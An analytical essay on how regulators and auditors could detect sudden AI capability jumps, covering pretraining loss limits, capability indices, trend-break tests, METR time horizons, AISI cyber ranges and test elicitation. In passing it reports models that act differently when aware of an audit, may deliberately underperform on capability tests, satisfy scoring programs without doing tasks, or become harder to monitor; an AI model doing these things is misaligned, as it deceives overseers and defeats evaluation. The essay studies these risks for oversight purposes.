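Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, each with a total loss of 180 (a byte is roughly one character of English). If one model splits the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but it comes entirely from how the models split the text. Dividing by bytes instead gives both models a loss of 0.18 per byte, or 0.26 bits per byte after dividing by ln 2.

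OpenAI staff quickly replied to Davidmanheim that this correction is easy, and Ivanov made a similar one for his open models. But it may matter for OpenAI's own curve, because the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the published figures don't allow for this. If the new tokenizer split the test code into 5 percent fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 on GPT-4's scale. OpenAI would then have made progress in pretraining during a period that looks flat, and the later break would be less dramatic.

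A change of tokenizer is a poor explanation for the steep fall in 2026, though. To lower the loss from 0.876 to 0.761 that way alone, OpenAI would have had to switch to a tokenizer that used 15 percent more tokens for the same code.

Measuring loss per byte doesn't make losses on different test texts comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, and some code is easier to predict. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not the values. Even comparing the slopes can mislead, because the same improvement in a model may lower the loss more on one codebase than on another.

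### The test text

OpenAI admits it used a small amount of test text. This matters less when comparing models, because every model is tested on the same passages, and a passage that is unusually hard for one is probably hard for the others. Suppose the difference between two models' losses varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100,000 independent tokens, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.0016. Chance could then easily explain a gap of 0.002, like the one between o1 and o3, but not the drop of 0.029 from GPT-6.2 Astra to the unreleased model. Tokens from the same file are not independent, so the true uncertainty would be larger.

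A narrow test is a more serious problem than a small one. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement, partly because OpenAI tests on code and developers have trained recent models with more emphasis on code. The loss could then fall faster on code than on anything else.

Ivanov's experiment is the best available check. He measured loss separately on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, using only material written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of results were strongly correlated, and his estimate barely changed with which set he used. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, but Ivanov tested open models, and OpenAI may have changed its data more abruptly than the developers of those models did. Measuring the loss of OpenAI's 13 models on ordinary prose would test the explanation directly.

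*Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) argues that a single collection of held-out text hides how well a model fits different kinds of language, and introduces a benchmark that covers 546 domains. If a new model's loss falls sharply in programming but not in law or medicine, a change in training data is a likely cause. A fall of similar size in every domain more likely reflects a better method or more compute.

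### The argument over loss limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would not exceed a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone, such as developing a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. However, he does not set a limit or say who would check compliance (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*).

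There may be little time to settle these details. At the recent rate, OpenAI's pretraining loss would fall from 0.732 in November 2026 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with almost a year and a half at the old rate.

Pretraining loss has an advantage over a compute threshold for detecting software-driven capability jumps, because it responds to better pretraining methods as well as to bigger training runs. Kaplan agrees that loss reflects a model's abilities much better than training compute does and calls it an excellent research tool, but he objects to using it as a limit.

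One weakness of pretraining loss as a signal is that developers could make it look worse with little harm to their products. They could change how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) declines at the end of training, add a secondary training objective, or format the test text in a way their model handles badly. Reinforcement learning could then recover most of the lost performance. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so the company would lose no business. By contrast, to get a low score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

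The formula shows that a developer could raise a model's average loss substantially with a small change. If the model gave a probability of one in a billion to one correct token in every hundred, its average loss would rise by about 0.2, which is more than OpenAI's entire improvement since GPT-4. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

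An auditor would spot that trick immediately. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worry more about changes with a plausible innocent purpose. For example, a company might train a model to predict several tokens at a time, or to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. There is no agreement on whether ordinary loss would be a fair measure of such a model.

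Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much more intensive reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Flawed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing what people want. In an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training together, the misalignment score was 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the most capable. But Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because of the audit. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan's evidence is too weak to show which approach is safer.

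Larsen and colleagues raise another difficulty, which applies to detection as much as to pacing. A company that had reached the limit could keep looking for better pretraining methods and stockpile them. Its published loss would stay flat while its ability to train a better model grew. If it later broke the agreement, or someone stole the methods, capability could rise very quickly. Loss measured on finished models therefore shows a software gain only after a company has used that gain in a full training run.

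They still support loss limits. A delay is useful even if some of the lost progress returns later, and a company might never catch up if the limit lasts or governments lift it gradually. They expect auditors to notice the worst attempts to game the limits, and the rules could then improve. Loss limits neglect post-training, which they see as a reason to add further limits rather than reject this one. Their support depends on a reasonable third party judging compliance, and they would be much more enthusiastic if companies also limited research into new pretraining methods.

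This is a reasonable argument for a partial measure, though the measure may not achieve much on its own. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. If Ivanov's estimate applies to leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

There is a good argument for detecting jumps by publishing loss figures with no limit attached, because a developer has much less reason to distort a number that doesn't restrict it. If passing a limit of 0.70 had serious consequences, a regulator would also have to examine how the company produced the number.

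### What an auditor would need to trust the number

An auditor would first have to confirm that the reported loss belongs to the right model. A company could report the loss of an earlier or deliberately weakened version, so the auditor should measure the loss on the same weights that went into post-training. They should also have the company's record of when pretraining ended, because the model may be released months later.

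The test text should be secret, recent and varied, and the auditor should choose it. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build one collection to use for all the leading companies. Measuring loss per byte would remove most of the tokenizer problem. The auditor would still need to search the training data for copies or close imitations of the text. Older models would also have to be rescored on the same collection to give the trend a consistent baseline.

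To check for gaming, the auditor would have to read the training code and examine the data. Larsen and colleagues suggest a short extra round of training to bring out abilities that a company may have hidden. If the loss fell sharply after a small amount of ordinary next-token training, the original figure was probably misleading.

Finding the cause of a drop in loss would require the company's compute records, including the compute used for teacher models and synthetic data, and loss figures from small runs of the old and new recipes. Those small runs would also be the best evidence of methods the company had discovered but not yet used at full scale. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could examine the small runs as they happened, if the promises cover research experiments as well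 as finished models.

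## Finding a jump in benchmark trends

Pretraining loss doesn't capture gains from post-training, longer thinking and better tools. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, test the finished model with all three. But a single benchmark is useful only briefly, because leading models soon get nearly everything right. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into a capability index and look for a change in how fast the best score rises.

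### How an index puts benchmarks on one scale

The best-known index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Its formula comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who took different exams:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes as a model becomes more capable.

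In its description of the method, Epoch AI compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes (0.08 and 0.21, respectively). As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI separates similar models better, but over a narrower range of capability. A model needs about 13 more capability points to go from 20 to 80 percent on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML.

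Nobody knows these values beforehand, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the observed scores. This works even with many scores missing, as long as enough models have taken several of the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues, who introduced the method, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left release dates and compute figures out of the search, so the steady rise they found over time was not built into the method.

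The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two.

Anthropic calls its internal version AECI. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's tests, AECI uses the same kind of formula as ECI and about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data. But it adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Because few models and benchmarks connect the internal data to the public data, AECI scores are not directly comparable to ECI scores.

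### Testing for a break

The simplest test for a trend break is to fit one straight line to the record-setting scores, then fit two lines that meet at a breakpoint, and compare the fits. Two lines always fit at least as well as one because they have extra parameters. The comparison is fair only if the researcher penalises those parameters or checks which version better predicts the scores of models left out of the fit.

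Epoch AI studied 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which had set a new record on the index. It tried 5,000 possible breakpoints and found that April 8, 2024 fit best. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year until that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90 percent. Even after a penalty for the added complexity, the evidence favoured two lines over one by 13.5 to 1 on one standard criterion and by 5.7 to 1 on a stricter one.

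Epoch AI then repeated the analysis on randomly resampled versions of the data. The 90 percent interval ran from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the acceleration and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore fairly good, but the size and date of the change are uncertain.

Ho and colleagues found almost the same thing in their own data, a 1.95-fold acceleration around April 2024. Their detector's threshold was 2.0, so it would have narrowly missed the clearest acceleration on record.

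Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested predictions instead. It fitted a curve to the models released up to a certain date, measured how well the curve predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. It did this with eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, and four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model completes half the time), an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML alone.

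Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the fourth, WeirdML, showed none. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is not how developers have recently trained their models. But the researchers had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so they could have missed a break in the trend.

### The link to reasoning models

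For the three measures that accelerated, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year on the ECI since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

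September 2024 falls five months after the best breakpoint and outside its 90 percent interval, so the dates don't seem to match. The one-off jump may explain the mismatch. Epoch AI required its two lines to meet, so the fit could represent a sudden jump only by starting the steeper line early. With slopes of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year, a jump of about three points in September would move the meeting point back to April.

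Reasoning models are mostly a software invention, but this acceleration did not come from software alone. Epoch AI points out that within the same few months, developers did more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and models used more inference compute to answer each question. The index combines the effects of all three changes.

### How long a doubling takes to show

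How long it takes to detect a break depends on how noisy the scores are and how often new models come out. The noise level in the following illustration is assumed.

Suppose that an index normally rises 13.6 points a year, which is about the rate Anthropic calculated for its models before Mythos Preview, and that the rate then doubles. A model released t months later will, on average, be 13.6 × t ÷ 12, or about 1.13 × t, points above the old line. Individual scores scatter around the average with a standard deviation of s. If an observer calls a model clearly above the line once it exceeds the line by 2s, the average model gets there after

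t = 2s ÷ 1.13 months

The observer also has to wait for a release. This table assumes that the company released a model just as the rate doubled, so the next one comes a full interval later:

| Noise, s | Average model is 2s above the line after | Wait with a release every month | Every 3 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.8 months | 2 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 2 points | 3.5 months | 4 months | 6 months | 6 months |
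| 4 points | 7.1 months | 8 months | 9 months | 12 months |

Two points is a realistic amount of noise. GPT-5.2 scores 152 in Epoch AI's 2025 data, with a 90 percent interval from 149 to 157, which corresponds to a standard deviation of a little over 2 points.

These waits are somewhat optimistic. When the average excess is exactly 2s, any given model has an even chance of falling short of 2s because of noise. For an 84 percent chance of seeing the excess, the average has to reach 3s, which takes 5.3 months instead of 3.5 when the noise is 2 points. The old line is also uncertain, especially if the observer fitted it to only eight or ten models.

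It takes even longer to tell a doubled rate from a one-off jump. With noise of 2 points and a release every three months, a model released six months after the rate doubles would be on average 6.8 points above the old line, but a single jump of 6.8 points would look the same. After a year, the average excess would be 13.6 points if the rate had doubled and still 6.8 if there had been a one-off jump. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so the observer could tell the two cases apart with reasonable confidence a year after the gain began.

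Including models from many companies gives more data. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, which pooled dozens of models a year, noise affected detection time far more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half to four times the usual level made detection take about four times as long. But pooling helps less if only one company has found the better method, because the other companies' models continue on the old trend.

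### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Mythos Preview's AECI score was 5.8 points above the trend line through Anthropic's earlier frontier models, or about five months ahead of that trend. Anthropic tested three breakpoints, one at each of the three previous models, and found that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3. The highest figure comes from the latest breakpoint, where the new slope depends on only one later model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the trend would continue.

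Mythos Preview also stood out in cybersecurity. Epoch AI built an index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write code that exploits a software flaw. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. But Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 depends on the tests. In *How good is Mythos?*, pointestimate considers the two models clearly tied on the evaluations run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body.

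Mythos Preview may not have been ahead of trend on the public ECI. Epoch AI had not yet published a score when Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reported an outside estimate that put the model on trend. A reader replied that this estimate only converts Anthropic's own scores to Epoch AI's scale, so it is not a second measurement. But it does compare Mythos Preview with the best models from every company. Todd notes that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, so some of the apparent jump may have been Anthropic catching up.

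The choice of benchmarks could also matter. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Claude have had this pattern of strengths. A constant advantage in coding would raise every Claude score and leave the slope unchanged. An emphasis on coding tasks could create a false break only if Claude's coding improved much faster than its other skills, and the gain would then be real but narrower than the index suggests.

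Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was only about 1 point above the old trend. Opus 4.7 didn't affect Anthropic's test for a break, because the test uses only models that set a new record. The test can therefore still show a faster trend even when the company's next model falls back to the old one.

thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, argues that Mythos Preview was above trend because it was larger. Opus models belong to a smaller class, so they would not get that benefit. This explanation fits the evidence well. If Anthropic had found a much better training method that worked at any size, one might expect Opus 4.7 to have gained from it too, unless the discovery came too late. The result says much less about whether Mythos Preview sped up Anthropic's research, since the company had little time to use one model to improve the other.

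A larger training run might explain the jump. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which Todd takes as a sign that it was about five times as large. If Anthropic trained it on the same amount of text, it would have needed about five times as much pretraining compute. Ho and colleagues' estimates give a rough idea of how much that would raise its score. On their original scale, a fivefold increase in compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so 0.27 units is about 6.4 ECI points. With the separate values for each generation of Llama, the estimate ranges from about 4.6 to 7.7 points.

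The actual excess was 5.8 points, so a larger training run could explain all of it. But the calculation is crude because price is a poor guide to size, AECI points are not quite the same as ECI points, and the estimates of how much compute raises scores come from older Meta models. The old trend also already included some growth in compute.

Anthropic instead concluded, after interviewing the people involved, that the gains it could identify came from human research without significant help from AI. That would make at least part of the jump a software gain, but Anthropic kept the details secret because they could help competitors. Both explanations may be partly right, and we cannot tell from the public scores how much each contributed.

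Mythos Preview no longer looks like an outlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR later estimated that AECI scores had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Nobody could have known this from the scores in April.

### What could produce a false break or hide a real one

**Saturated benchmarks.** Saturation affects an index less than it affects any single benchmark, but an index still needs some tests that the best models find hard. By the formula, a model at 160 should score about 95.5 percent on ARC-AGI and a model at 165 about 98.4 percent, whereas a five-point improvement from 145 to 150 would raise the score from 48 to 72 percent. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were too easy for Mythos Preview, which is one reason the model's score was so uncertain.

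A big enough jump might delay the score. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted benchmark results are between 10 and 90 percent. If a new model did almost perfectly on nearly every benchmark, researchers would have to find harder tests before they could place it on the scale.

**Training towards the tests.** Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers train towards popular benchmarks by comparing nine benchmarks on which leading developers had publicly reported results with ten on which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first set, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress. Chance could easily explain this difference.

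This is reassuring about the benchmarks themselves, but developers can also train heavily on whole subjects. The three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's 2026 study are concentrated in programming and mathematics, the subjects best suited to reinforcement learning. A model that programs better is still more capable, but faster progress in these subjects does not establish that progress also accelerated in law or management.

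Whether progress appears to accelerate can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose three models come out a year apart and score 130, 140 and 160, so the yearly gain doubles from 10 points to 20. Another scale could rank the models in the same order but score them 130, 145 and 160, making the gains equal. As Lewis argues, no existing measure of AI capability has units known to be equal.

Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve in their formula with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, and it fitted about equally well. METR's time horizon provides a better check, because its unit is the time a skilled person would need to do a task. It also shows an acceleration, which Epoch AI estimates at only 40 percent from October 2024, compared with 90 percent from April 2024 on the ECI. Progress is more likely to have really sped up because both scales show it, but the size of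 the acceleration clearly depends on the scale.

Adding more models does not remove an error that affects many of them at once. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks because few models have done well on them yet. The scores of the first models to succeed may then be too high. If several new models are tested on the same overestimated benchmark, their scores rise together, which looks like a trend break.

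Epoch AI's three positive results are not fully independent either, because the ECI and the mathematics index share some benchmarks. Researchers can check how much an index depends on particular benchmarks by leaving some out. Anthropic did this and found that the acceleration it had measured was relatively stable, but it still considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty.

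Anyone who looks at the data, tries 5,000 break dates and keeps the one that fits best will find an apparent break in some datasets that contain only noise. The usual penalties for more flexible models may not fully correct for this. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, the false alarm rate ranged from 14 to 54 percent, depending on the noise and how long data had been collected. Epoch AI adds that a real acceleration may be gradual, with no single break date.

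Testing predictions, as Epoch AI did in 2026, is a much better approach. Anthropic tried something similar by recalculating its index as of each past release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. The most convincing test would be to publish the old trend line, the expected noise and the rule for declaring a break, all before the next model arrives.

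### What a break can tell a regulator

A regulator who relied on the public index would usually learn of a gain late, because the new trend may not be clear until several more models have followed. Even the first score can be slow to arrive. Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its announcement but had not yet published an official score when Todd wrote about the model.

The index also contains only scores, so the regulator would still need the developer's compute records to find out what caused the break.

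## How often to test, and how hard to try

A capability index can't show a jump until someone tests the model. This delay matters more for software gains than for bigger training runs, because a large run takes weeks or months and leaves a trace in chip records, while a developer can give a model a new tool or more time to think within days. Even a prompt test can miss the gain if the testers don't get the model to perform at its best.

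### Four triggers for a test

One rule is to test each model before release. That should catch any gain already present in the version testers receive, whatever produced it. But it misses models a company uses only internally. In August 2026, for instance, Anthropic had an internal model with about the same pretraining loss as Fable 5.2, which it released in November.

A release test also misses later improvements. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer *checkpoint*, or saved version of the model's weights, succeeded in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That checkpoint also completed an industrial control simulation, which no earlier model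 had done, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the newer version is better at The Last Ones. If the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes about 18 percent of the time. The industrial control result makes a real gain more likely.

Testing on a fixed schedule eventually catches every kind of gain, including those from better tools and longer thinking, but only at the next scheduled test. If a jump is equally likely on any day, the average delay before it is detected is half the interval between tests.

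Testing after a set amount of additional training is a poor way to catch software gains. DeepSeek's R1-Zero and, probably, OpenAI's o1 made large gains in mathematics through additional training that used less than a quarter as much compute as their pretraining. A rule that required a new test after every 25 percent increase in training compute would have missed R1-Zero's gains and probably o1's. Triggers based on effective compute would respond to better training methods, but not to better scaffolding, which needs no training.

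Testing after any material change to training, tools or inference budget is the best way to catch software gains, but it is hard to decide which changes are material. Anthropic's chief executive has described many improvements that each multiply efficiency by about 1.2. A company might reasonably think each one too small to justify a new test, yet four of them together roughly double its efficiency. The rule also misses gains that other people make, such as when a customer builds a much better scaffold around a model, because the developer hasn't made a change that would trigger a test.

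A sensible policy would require tests after material changes and at fixed dates. To decide whether a change is material, the company should count everything it has changed since the last full test.

### How much can change between tests

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 20, find that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If d is the doubling time and m is the number of months between tests, the horizon grows between them by a factor of

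growth = 2^(m ÷ d)

Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. The table uses a doubling time of seven months for that older pace. It also includes a hypothetical doubling time of 1.8 months, in case a software gain doubles the pace of progress again.

| Time between tests | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
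|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to test every three months, but its 2024 revision let up to six months of post-training improvements accumulate between tests. Six months now brings more than threefold growth, compared with less than twofold at the older rate. To keep growth between tests below twofold at the current rate, a company would have to test at least every 3.6 months.

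The best public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks. If the trend continued, that would rise to about 86 hours after six months and 270 hours, or almost seven 40-hour working weeks, after a year. A regulator that tests only once a year could be relying on badly outdated results for most of the year.

The growth rate seems fairly reliable, at least compared with the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If the new estimate were off by 10 percent, growth would be between 2.9- and 3.6-fold over six months and between 8- and 13-fold over a year.

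The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That matters for deciding whether a model has reached a dangerous level, but an error that shifts every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth between tests. ErnestScribbler couldn't check for one bias that might affect growth. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, their quick times would make those tasks seem shorter than they are, and recent progress would look slower than it was.

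Equal multiples of task length aren't always equal improvements, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, each doubling of task length adds roughly the same difficulty. The calculation in the table is therefore more meaningful for today's models than for those of a few years ago.

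### METR's new tasks

METR estimates a model's time horizon by giving it tasks of different lengths, measured by how long skilled people took to do them or how long METR estimates they would take. It fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, then finds the length at which that chance is 50 percent. For a precise estimate, METR needs many tasks that are hard for the model.

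By early 2026, METR was running short of long tasks. In January, it expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number taking at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). But it had measured human times for only 5 of those 31. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. So although METR tested Opus 4.6 soon after its release, it couldn't tell whether the horizon had barely moved or had risen more than tenfold.

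The method of analysis also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake. The correction lowered recent models' time horizon estimates by up to 20 percent but affected earlier models less. In May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The November update adds tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Kinniment and colleagues find that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Models do worse when the work needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In another, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers found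 borderline useful at best.

The 27-hour figure covers only tasks with checkable answers, which are also the tasks developers can most easily use for reinforcement learning. METR's headline measure should therefore respond strongly to a better reinforcement learning method, but it could miss a jump in the ability to choose a good research question. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, though those results are harder to turn into a single number.

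METR also can't test every model. It warns that its published horizons are not a complete record, and in mid-2026 it listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without a published horizon.

### A jump that a test revealed without compute data

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to take over the network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run that finished (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The totals were 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

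Luck is a very poor explanation for this. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, all three failures would fall to Sol and all 12 successes to GPT-6.2 Astra by chance only about once in 455 times. A tester could have seen the jump without knowing how OpenAI trained these models. But without that knowledge, the results can't show whether better software or a larger training run caused it.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the network had no active defenders. A setup error also gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore don't show what an ordinary user could do with the public models, or how the models would fare against a company whose security staff were fighting back. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, about a week before the launch, so a government body can get such a result before the public gets the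 model. AISI published this one after the launch.

A jump from no successes to nothing but successes can also make the improvement look larger than it is. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like The Last Ones, and one mistake ruins the attempt. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete the attack only 3 percent of the time, but at 99 percent per step it will complete it 72 percent of the time. Counting completed steps measures the change better and gives an earlier warning. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, although it finished only three times.

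A test with many separate problems showed a large but less dramatic gain. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38 percent), compared with 34 (15 percent) for Sol. Two testers found a jump using different tasks, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of either test.

### Why tests read low

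*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. METR first uses a small set of development tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs each task in the larger test set six times. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but tasks and equipment break, and staff have to check the results. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Testers who skip the preparation may mistake a faulty connection or an unsuitable tool for a lack of capability.

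Safeguards can completely hide a capability gain. On OpenAI's test set of attempts to bypass the cyber safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. If AISI had left the safeguards on, Astra could have looked weaker than Sol despite being more capable.

Small inference budgets have a similar effect. According to Constantin, GPT-6 Astra's median success on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have counted at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes as failures. It might also have reported a big jump in capability between the two models when the newer one was mainly faster. A limit of $100 per run would also have cut off at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes, which had a median cost of $168.

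An old scaffold can hold back a new model, for instance by breaking a job into small pieces when the model no longer needs that help, or by lacking a useful tool. Testers who keep the old scaffold may therefore underestimate the new model, but if they replace it, the score reflects changes in both the model and the scaffold.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and act differently, as Fable 5.2 may have done in Anthropic's audit. The danger in a capability test is that the model will deliberately perform badly, which more time and better tools won't solve. Testers can look for odd patterns, such as solving difficult tasks but failing easier ones of the same kind, and a short round of extra training might bring out a hidden ability. Neither check would reliably catch a model that underperformed consistently.

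Some errors make scores too high. A model may satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, so METR searches for suspicious runs automatically and by hand, then has several people review them. Even when a model does the task, its score may overstate how well it would do in practice, because METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. METR has found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

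### Separating a better model from a better test

To find out whether a budget is too small, testers can run each model at several budgets and plot the scores. If a curve is still rising at the largest budget, the last score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. These are invented results for two models:

| Budget per task | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 40% |
| $4 | 48% | 54% |
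| $16 | 56% | 68% |

A test at $1 would show no improvement, while a test at $16 would show a 12-point improvement. The newer model is better at using extra time, and METR researchers think this ability was an important source of progress in 2024 and 2025.

Retesting an older model with a new scaffold helps separate improvements in the model from improvements in the scaffold. Suppose the older model scores 40 percent with the old scaffold and 50 percent with the new one, while the newer model scores 55 and 70 percent. The newer model is then 15 points better with the old scaffold and 20 points better with the new one. Comparing the older model on the old scaffold with the newer model on the new scaffold would show a 30-point jump, because that comparison also includes the effect of the scaffold.

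METR did something close to this in January, when it re-estimated older models' horizons with its larger set of tasks and new test equipment. The estimates changed mainly because of the different tasks and random variation, and relatively little because of the equipment. Without that comparison, readers might have mistaken some of the change for progress. Developers would need to keep old models available to testers for years, which is inconvenient but seems reasonable.

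Reserved tasks protect against a different error, in which a model may succeed at a task by remembering the answer from its training data. METR keeps some tasks private and won't run them through a hosting company that stores the inputs. It also has separate development tasks, so testers can adjust a scaffold as much as they like without fitting it to the tasks that determine the final score.

### A small test on every checkpoint

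Full evaluations are too slow to run every week, but a company could run a small fixed set of tasks on every checkpoint and start a full evaluation when the score changes. Early results can affect decisions. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release because of evaluations done during development.

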